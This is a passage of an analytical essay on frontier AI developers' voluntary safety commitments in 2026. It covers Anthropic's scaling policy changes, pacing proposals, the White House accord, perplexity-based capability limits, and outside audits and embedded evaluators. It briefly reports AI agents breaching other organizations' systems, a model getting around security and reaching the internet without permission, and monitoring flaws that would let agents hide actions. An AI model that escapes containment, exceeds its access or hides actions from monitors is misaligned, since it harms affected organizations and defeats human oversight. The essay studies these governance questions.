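The first version of the pledge let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe, but only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 Anthropic widened this exception considerably. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection and in a way that seriously endangered the world. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge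 the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended Anthropic's commitment to keep the pledge even if other developers did not. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, still separates what the company plans to do whatever others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could help a well-funded team develop new biological weapons, for example, Anthropic recommends that the industry make misuse and theft very difficult even for well-resourced attackers. It promises that its own protections will be at least as strong as its existing ones and cover more kinds of request, and that it will advise policymakers.

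Anthropic still commits to delaying its work in some circumstances, but only for models it calls highly capable. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it commits to |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
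| Strong evidence that all those with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay as needed to do so |
| Neither | No commitment to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

Anthropic falls in the bottom row if even one competitor with a highly capable model is careless. It also falls there if it cannot tell which case applies, and it admits that it will often lack the information to do so. This reverses the burden of proof in the old policy, which required Anthropic to wait unless it could point to a dangerous rival. Anthropic now has to wait only if it can establish that it is well ahead or that its rivals are careful.

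If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, the company must publish an analysis of how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. Both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision. Anthropic has also promised to say when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if their marginal risk is small.

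### The reasons and the objections

Anthropic says the change responds to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. It therefore withdrew a promise about future safeguards because it expected a rival to lack them, rather than dropping a safeguard already in place because a rival lacked it.

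MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a summary of the company's announcement, lists further reasons: the capability thresholds had turned out to be vaguer than expected, regulation was moving slowly, and one company could hardly meet the highest security requirements alone.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different defense of the change. Gallagher quotes him as saying the old rules created "enormous" pressure to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities. A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

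This is a serious argument, because a strict rule does little good if it distorts the measurements that trigger it. But the new policy creates a similar pressure. Anthropic's commitment to delay now ends when it stops believing it has a significant lead, so its staff have a reason to conclude that competitors are close behind.

Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, critics who had predicted this outcome in July 2024. They argued that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate rules that reduced their returns. Gallagher agrees with Anthropic that a company that pauses alone will be at a disadvantage, and thinks the old policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic. Gallagher wants independent bodies to write the standards and check compliance, which would also address Karnofsky's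 worry about biased measurements. Anthropic also says outside governance of all frontier developers is probably the best solution, but it was not willing to keep the pledge until such governance existed.

After the change, rivals and the public no longer have an assurance that Anthropic would pause. Anthropic is still free to do so, and clarified in April 2026 that it could pause in any circumstances it thought appropriate.

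### "If we do not, someone worse will"

People who defend competitor clauses often argue that if a careful developer holds back, a worse one will go ahead anyway. This can mean that restraint is useless, or that the careful developer does more good by continuing to compete.

Keeping a safeguard does no good if the rival's unguarded model is an equal substitute and the delay gives defenders no extra time. Suppose an unguarded model would lead to 100 successful cyberattacks a month, and a rival will release an equivalent one in four months. A leader that drops its safeguards today in anticipation causes 400 extra attacks and deprives defenders of four months to prepare. If it waits until the rival's model is out, and every attacker would use that model anyway, dropping the safeguards causes no extra attacks. Anthropic's 2024 wording, which covered a rival about to pass a threshold, could have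 allowed it to act too early.

The case for staying in the race is harder to assess because it depends on how much safer the careful developer is. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% if a careful developer builds the most powerful AI first and 30% if a careless one does. If the careful developer stays in the race, it has an even chance of winning, and the overall risk is 25%. If it pauses, its chance of winning falls to 20% and the overall risk rises by 3 percentage points, to 28%.

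That advantage is easy to lose. If the careful developer's participation makes everyone hurry and adds 3 percentage points to the risk whoever wins, taking part is no better than pausing. The same is true if it keeps up by dropping safeguards and its own chance of causing a disaster rises from 20% to 26%. A developer that uses this argument to justify relaxing one safeguard after another therefore gives up the safety advantage that justified its participation.

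The argument becomes an excuse when the developer has not checked these conditions, or would drop the safeguard whether or not they hold. One warning sign is that every competitor can use the same argument. Williams and colleagues expect companies to overrate their own safeguards and underrate those of others, so several developers could each sincerely believe that the rest are worse. Another warning sign is that the developer would lose very little by keeping the safeguard, as when it refuses requests for help with nerve agents even if a rival's model grants them.

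Developers who believe that holding back alone can lose them ground sometimes hold back anyway. OpenAI made this argument in a post described in ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), but it had paused training of its most capable models and acknowledged the competitive disadvantage.

### Does a good example raise standards?

Supporters of safety frameworks hope for a race to the top, in which one developer's example leads others to raise their standards. A reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and staff, and a company that acts early may influence later regulation. Anthropic's policy includes a version of this. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it will not necessarily delay a model to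 do so.

The spread of the frameworks is the best evidence for the claim. METR counted twelve companies with one by December 2025, a little over two years after Anthropic's first, and eight of the twelve included conditions for halting development. MarketNews reports that Anthropic credits its policy with prompting similar ones at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and with influencing laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic's example probably did help, but sixteen companies promised governments in May 2024 that they would publish such frameworks, so some might have done so anyway. Writing a framework is also much easier than delaying a model.

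Weaker rules seem to have spread in a similar way. Anthropic widened its competitor clause in October 2024, Google DeepMind introduced one in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April. By July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute had concluded that all three companies, along with Meta, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at dangerous thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that prominent reviewers share its concerns, but Anthropic's own documents confirm the changes to its pledge. The companies may have copied one another, or all responded to the same commercial pressure as dangerous capabilities came closer.

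The record is better for safeguards that developers can add without delaying a model for long. Anthropic introduced stronger filters against biological and chemical misuse in May 2025. By August, according to AI Lab Watch, OpenAI's filters were about as well documented as Anthropic's, but xAI's safeguards still had obvious gaps. Anthropic's example may have influenced OpenAI, which already took the problem seriously, but it had not yet influenced xAI, the least careful developer, on which a weakest-link safeguard depends.

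## How far have developers got with voluntary agreements?

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined them later. Each framework had to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point.

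METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty signatories were ten months late. One of the late signatories was Z.ai, which signed in Seoul as Zhipu AI, its earlier name, and later released GLM-5.3. DeepSeek and Moonshot never signed. The promises therefore covered the leading American developers but did little to constrain the Chinese open-weight developers a few months behind them. Those Chinese developers matter a great deal for a weakest-link safeguard against misuse.

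The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary but gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. None of the large Chinese developers was among the first signatories.

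Signing an agreement is weak evidence of how careful a company is in practice. The Future of Life Institute tries to measure that in its summer 2026 index, which gives nine companies grades from C+ to F. The best grade in the previous edition, from December 2025, was also a C+. The institute collects evidence from public documents and an optional company questionnaire. A panel of outside experts then grades each company in several areas, such as risk assessment and governance, and the institute averages the results.

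This method rewards companies that publish a lot, so a company with good but secret safeguards will score badly. The averaging is a bigger problem for anyone interested in collective safeguards. A company with an A for governance and an F for protection against misuse would get a C overall, the same as a company with a C in both, although the first company's model would be far more useful to a terrorist.

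### From a conditional pause to pacing

None of these agreements limits how fast a company develops more capable models. Developers began to seriously discuss such limits in June 2026, when Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a report on how much of its research the company was handing over to AI. It warned that AI systems might eventually design and train their own successors without human help, which is called recursive self-improvement.

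Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a pause, but set demanding conditions for using it. Several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to stop on the same terms, according to Fortune (2026). They would also need to agree on what would start and end the pause and who would oversee it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Anthropic objected to pausing alone because, although it could do so immediately, this would mainly change which company was in front (quoted in *What's Happening Now*).

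The blog Tech Trenches called Anthropic's conditional commitment "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will." The condition is indeed unlikely to be met, but rivals still learned from it what Anthropic would do if others complied. That is useful in an assurance game, where each developer wants to comply as long as it expects the rest to.

In July, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the signature list on 28 July, when it had 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter of them anonymous. The total later passed 1,300. According to the think tank IFP, the signatories claimed that the companies were close to fully automating AI research and that this would be dangerous. They asked the US government to build the capacity to slow such research through international coordination,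 but not necessarily to use it yet. They could not commit their employers to anything, but a company that depends on a few thousand specialists has reason to listen when so many of them agree.

By mid-September OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all admitted that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during security tests, and Google soon admitted the same, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of AI development. One was the most serious case, the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over much of the internet. The other reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

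Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. Current models do show the relevant failures, so he believed an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger. He used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take long enough to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

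His plan had three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that this step lets others watch what Anthropic does, and that every step that would slow the company down depended on other companies or governments.

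Rivals replied quickly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that frontier development needed pacing and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Hassabis also expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that developers did not need to slow down together, and said that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

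Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports that President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins," and that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold China back. By the end of September, most leading American developers favored pacing in principle, but none had agreed to a speed, and the two governments best placed to enforce one were unwilling to do so.

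### OpenAI stops for its own reasons

OpenAI slowed down several times, though not as part of any agreement. In August, after the Hugging Face breach, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behavior. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models again in September, after one of them got around security measures and reached the internet without permission. On 28 September, according to KTVU, OpenAI halted the rollout of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because researchers were concerned about unauthorized behavior.

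These decisions are evidence that developers can show restraint despite competition. OpenAI stopped without waiting for its rivals to do the same, and a developer probably gives up more by halting a finished model than by postponing one it has only planned.

OpenAI's containment measures are weaker evidence about collective safeguards than they might seem. An agent that attacks other companies exposes OpenAI to lawsuits, investigations and worried customers, so OpenAI had selfish reasons to fix the problem. Containment is also worth having whatever competitors do. A developer that delays a model because strangers might misuse it benefits much less, particularly if those people can use another developer's model instead.

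The pauses don't seem to have held OpenAI back for long. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, discusses a graph that OpenAI published in November. The graph shows GPT-6.2 far ahead of the models of a year earlier, and an unreleased internal model further ahead still. OpenAI may have trained both before it paused, or it may have resumed training soon afterwards.

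### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the companies' first joint agreement of this period. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no legal force, and a company that breaks it faces only embarrassment and perhaps the government's displeasure.

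On 3 December, officials met the companies and announced the first deadlines, which CNA (2026) lists:

| Deadline | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for checking, among other things, that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways |
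| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance |

The accord is easier to check than the Seoul promises, because outsiders can easily see whether a company has hired an auditor by a certain date. Its membership is also good for an agreement of this kind, and includes Meta, which refused to sign the EU code, and xAI, which signed only part of it. But no Chinese developer signed the accord, and neither did Mistral.

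The deadlines are all for procedures, and each company sets its own standards. A careless company could therefore comply as fully as a careful one by writing down minimum standards and having an auditor confirm that it meets them. If one of the six set a very low standard for containing its agents, the other five would have no grounds for complaint. A company could also meet every deadline while training its next model as fast as its computers allow.

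### A common limit on capability

On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on a capability limit and not cross it until they had met a safety milestone, after which they would agree on the next limit. One possible milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which are tools that check the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that Altman backed the proposal.

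A shared limit requires a shared measurement, and Pachocki suggested perplexity, supplemented by others. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads the text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ.

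Perplexity is e raised to that power. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI published its own scores. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists them with the abilities that appeared at each level. The values in the middle column below come from the formula.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
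|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further abilities that OpenAI expects but cannot name |

The step from 0.76 to 0.70 is smaller than the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Pachocki thought that AI-assisted research could produce many rapid advances in this stage of training as soon as 2027, and that work on monitoring would probably not keep up.

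The measurement has two serious weaknesses. David Manheim raises the first in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token without making them any better at prediction. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the sum of −ln pᵢ is 1,000 for both. If the first splits the passage into 1,250 tokens and the second into 1,450, they score 0.80 and 0.69. Under a limit of 0.70, only the second model's developer would have to stop. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion, as long as everyone used the same text and nobody trained on it.

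The second weakness, which Mowshowitz points out, is harder to fix. Perplexity measures only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Most of the improvement came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason at length. A perplexity limit would have allowed all of it, which is presumably why Pachocki wanted other measurements too.

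Mint notes that Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should begin. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that he did not specify how to measure the safety milestone or who would verify it, and that early coverage mentioned no response from other laboratories.

To make the proposal, OpenAI published scores that, as Pachocki acknowledged, gave competitors a clearer view of its position. Mowshowitz thanks the company for accepting that disadvantage. Small risks like this can build trust in an assurance game. Competitors lose little by publishing their own scores in return, and everyone learns whether the others are willing to reciprocate before anyone has to stop training.

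### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. It was using the time to improve its models' alignment and the security of their weights. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that more than 100 technical employees moved from developing capabilities to this kind of work.

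Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Existing models remained on sale.

Anthropic did not make any of this conditional on its rivals. In February it had withdrawn its promise to pause regardless of what others did, and in June it had argued that pausing alone would achieve much less. The delay shows that a developer may voluntarily hold back even if it is unwilling to promise to do so. A promise would have been more valuable to the public, though, because rivals and governments can't plan around restraint that a company might not exercise.

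ABC News reports that Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival were three months, the delay would use up almost half of it. METR had also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks brings about as much progress as three months did then.

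How much the delay protects the public depends on what it is for. If it only postponed a dangerous capability, it would help only if nobody else reached that capability in the meantime. But better protection against theft helps even if every rival continues at full speed, because thieves have one fewer poorly guarded model to steal. By this standard Anthropic chose well, since security and alignment work remains useful after the delay ends.

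Anthropic also introduced an experimental rule to slow recursive self-improvement. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that alignment, security and safety research are exempt.

The rule delays progress by less than 14 days, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. If the new model would make them 20% faster, they do 14 days of work during the wait instead of the equivalent of 16.8, and they need a little over two days with the new model to make up the difference. If the new model would triple their speed, the wait would set them back more than nine days. So the rule has the most effect when a new model speeds up research sharply, which is also when a delay is most useful. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress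 to require would have a much larger effect.

The strongest criticism is that nobody outside Anthropic can check any of this. The company chose the original date, will choose the new one, and decides which research counts as safety work. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because it had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its share sale on 26 October, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay on the same day as Amodei's. Lotz describes it as calling for shared safety standards and limits on how intelligent AI can become, but doesn't mention a matching delay.

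### What did restraint cost?

Rivals kept releasing models. Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November, while Anthropic had yet to start training its next model. But Anthropic's customers hadn't lost anything yet, because the company had released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic can't start losing customers because of the delay until the point in 2027 when the postponed model would have gone on sale.

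Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release between February and June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months, according to Tech Trenches. Yet Anthropic's revenue grew by about 147% in the second quarter, when Mythos was mostly unavailable, from about $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion. It grew by about 47% in the third quarter, to $17 billion. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) collects the dollar figures from the company's prospectus and press reports.

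The revenue figures show only that Anthropic could afford the delay. They don't show that withholding a model raises revenue, because Anthropic was selling other products that customers badly wanted, and a faster release might have brought in even more. Market shares would be a better guide because they account for growth in the whole market, but there don't seem to be any reliable ones for the weeks after 30 November, and changes over a few weeks would mean little anyway.

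Anthropic had been on the stock market for only eleven days when it announced the delay. Its shares rose 15.9% that day, from $91.88 to $106.45, adding roughly $190 billion to the company's value. Some people might take this as proof that investors reward restraint.

That would be a mistake, for several reasons. The prospectus had already told investors about a delay, so part of the announcement wasn't news. On the same day, MSCI added the shares to its global indexes, which requires funds tracking those indexes to buy them. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* also mentions rumors of strong November sales and reports of a forthcoming announcement about encryption. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) concludes that nobody can tell from outside which of these factors was decisive, and notes that the shares slipped the next day. The shares had also risen about 24% between their low on 25 November and the close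 on 27 November, before Amodei's essay appeared.

Even a clean measurement would not settle what restraint costs. In the race models, a careful developer runs a small risk of losing a very large prize. Suppose a delay raises the chance that Anthropic permanently loses its position by 2 percentage points, and the position is worth $500 billion. The expected cost is $10 billion, but 98 times out of 100 the delay would cause no loss for an observer to see. If Anthropic did fall behind in 2027, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the delay was to blame or a rival had a better idea.

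Developers also choose when to delay, and they will tend to do it when they have a comfortable lead, a new product on sale, or security work that they would soon have needed to do anyway. The delays that actually happen are therefore likely to set developers back less than the average delay would, and much less than the long, repeated delays that a serious pacing agreement might require. The evidence from 2026 shows that a leading developer can withstand a delay of six weeks, but it provides very little evidence about whether one could withstand six months.

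A delay can also leave a developer with less room for the next one. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer has room for precautions only to the extent that it is ahead. If Anthropic spends six weeks of a three-month lead delaying in December and finds something alarming in its new model in the summer, it will have less time left to deal with it, unless its rivals have slowed down too.

### Are the leaders protecting their position?

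Some critics think the leading companies are calling for restraint to entrench themselves. Anthropic raised the possibility of a pause in June, three days after announcing that it had filed a draft for its share sale. Gary Marcus, a researcher and longtime critic of the industry, said the company was promoting an option it did not plan to use. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, accused it of warning about disaster, racing ahead anyway, and then asking the government to save people from Anthropic. Outlook Business reports both reactions. Leo Fan, the founder of a computing company, told the Miami Herald that a pause only a few laboratories could implement begins to look like a "competitive moat".

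Fan's version describes a mechanism, so it is easier to assess than claims about motives. If outside audits and embedded evaluators cost every developer $50 million a year, the expense would be negligible for a company with revenue of $17 billion a quarter, but a newcomer with revenue of $100 million a year could hardly afford it. A rule that made every developer stop on the same day would also help the leaders, because it would freeze the current ranking.

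A common limit on capability holds back the leader first, because it has to wait at the limit while the others catch up. Pachocki's proposal would therefore be a poor way for OpenAI or Anthropic to stay ahead, at least until the followers reached the limit too. Anthropic's 14-day rule applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a company in second or third place would rarely have to wait under it. Whether pacing entrenches the leaders depends on its design, and the designs the leaders proposed in November favor them less than the critics' argument would predict. The cost of audits is a more reasonable worry, which lawmakers could reduce by exempting small developers whose models are well behind the frontier.

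Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of hype and of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself. He responds mostly by citing the company's record. In the second essay, he writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission, and that its example raises standards in the rest of the industry. He asks new employees who joined because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

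In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise safety practices because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also objects that by racing to build more powerful AI, Anthropic leads others to race as well. He argues that Anthropic does not have to be in front to set an example, since Amodei concedes that this still works to some extent from behind. He writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite real short-term disadvantages and sometimes doesn't.

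A developer's motives for a delay affect whether rivals believe in it more than whether it works. Six extra weeks of security work make model weights harder to steal, even if Anthropic did the work to impress investors. But a competitor that thinks Anthropic's campaign is a sales pitch will not slow down in response, and Anthropic can't persuade that competitor otherwise by publishing another essay.

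## Can outsiders tell whether a developer is complying?

Verification means that outsiders check whether a developer does what it agreed to do. A competitor that distrusts Anthropic's essays might still believe an outsider who had worked inside the company and checked its compliance. Anthropic wants similar assurance about its rivals, and in June it made verification a condition of any joint pause, according to Tom's Hardware. The difficulty of verification depends mainly on where the evidence is.

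### What outsiders can see

Anyone with an ordinary account can test a released model by sending it a few hundred dangerous requests and counting the refusals, or by checking whether its pictures carry a watermark. A developer might train the model to behave better when it detects a test, but testers can make their requests look like other users' requests.

Large training runs leave traces outside the company, because the developer needs suppliers for its chips, buildings and power. If a cluster has 100,000 chips and each uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site needs 140 megawatts, which is more than 100,000 American homes use. Outsiders can get a fair idea from these traces of how much computing power a developer has, but they can't tell whether it is training a new model or serving customers.

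For the remaining safeguards, nearly all the evidence is in the developer's own records and its employees' memories.

| What outsiders want to check | Where the evidence is | What a developer could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, watermarks and other released behavior | In the product | Better behavior toward suspected testers |
| Size and timing of large training runs | In chip sales, buildings and power use | What the chips are doing |
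| Training methods, internal use of new models, weight security, staff effort | In company records and employees' memories | Almost everything, unless an insider talks or inspectors get in |

A developer that defects secretly will prefer to break promises of the kind in the bottom row. Customers would notice missing refusals within days, and hiding a large undeclared cluster would require builders and suppliers to keep quiet. But if Anthropic broke its 14-day rule and put a new model to work on capabilities research after three days, customers wouldn't notice and satellites wouldn't detect it. Anthropic also decides which research is exempt, so its staff could break the rule without quite admitting it to themselves.

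### How likely does detection have to be?

Let G be what a developer gains by omitting a safeguard, L what it loses if somebody catches it, and p the chance of that. If the developer keeps the gain either way, omission is worth G − pL on average. Compliance therefore pays when

p × L > G.

If omitting a safeguard is worth $2 billion to a developer and getting caught would cost it $10 billion in fines and lost customers, the probability of getting caught, p, has to exceed 20% to deter it. At 10%, the developer can expect to gain $1 billion by cheating, while at 30% it can expect to lose $1 billion. Deterrence depends on the developer's own estimate of p, so even thorough inspections won't deter a developer that thinks they are superficial.

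If inspectors also wrongly accuse compliant developers 5% of the time, complying has an expected cost of $0.5 billion, so the threshold for p rises to 25%.

Deterrence is much harder when the prize is a lasting lead. If such a lead is worth $500 billion and skipping a safeguard raises a developer's chance of getting it by 4 percentage points, the expected gain is $20 billion. A $10 billion loss wouldn't deter the developer even if detection were certain. With a 20% chance of detection, the loss would have to exceed $100 billion. A developer that has won a decisive lead may also be too powerful for anyone to punish.

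Early detection helps more than a moderately larger fine. If inspectors caught the developer in time to take the gain away, for instance by making it delete the model, the developer would profit only when it went undetected. The condition would then be p × 10 > (1 − p) × 20, which is still demanding but no longer impossible, since it holds when p is above 67%.

### External audits

An external auditor visits at intervals and compares a company's records with its promises. The White House accord requires its signatories to hire one. Audits are fairly cheap and can cover many subjects, but they may miss what happens between visits, and auditors depend on the company for documents.

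An outsider can learn a lot from reading even one confidential document. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models and let METR, the non-profit evaluator, read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI sped up its research by less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

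Anthropic's policy counts a model as highly capable if it has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Honest people could disagree about a figure so close to the line, so this was hardly secret defection. But someone with only the public report couldn't have known how close the figure was.

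### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is employed by an outside organization but works inside the developer, following projects as they happen. Amodei's plan gives evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. The law firm Holland & Knight notes that bank supervisors already work this way, and that a company can admit evaluators without coordinating with its competitors.

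Outside evaluators have gained access in steps. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their unedited reasoning. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher into OpenAI for three weeks to study how it monitored its agents. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, as CNA reports in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

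In October, Anthropic went further and gave six METR researchers access similar to that of its own risk-assessment teams, and encouraged employees to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR is so far the only organization in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

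On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. For example, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

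| Evaluators | Size and length | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | 2 people, 3 weeks | A broad summary, without saying what OpenAI removed |
| METR's review of Anthropic's data, August–October | About 2.5 full-time people, 11 weeks | Its conclusions, and the fact that Anthropic removed evidence |
| METR embedded at Anthropic, from October | 6 people | Its own assessments, minus narrow categories such as customer data and model architecture |
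| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | 6 people, 4 months | Two reports, from which OpenAI may remove confidential information but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable |

These teams are so small that money is hardly the obstacle. METR's review of Anthropic's data took about 27 person-weeks, or half a year of one person's work. The larger burden on the company is its own specialists' time and the risk of letting outsiders in. Small teams also cover less. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and says that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners.

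Six people can still deter cheating if the company can't predict where they will look. If they examine a random 10% of projects each quarter and recognize any violation they see, they have a 10% chance of catching a violation that lasts one quarter, which is too low to deter cheating in the $2 billion example. They have a 41% chance of catching one that lasts five quarters, which is enough. So a small team is better at catching long-running omissions than a single decision to skip a test.

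### What METR found at Anthropic

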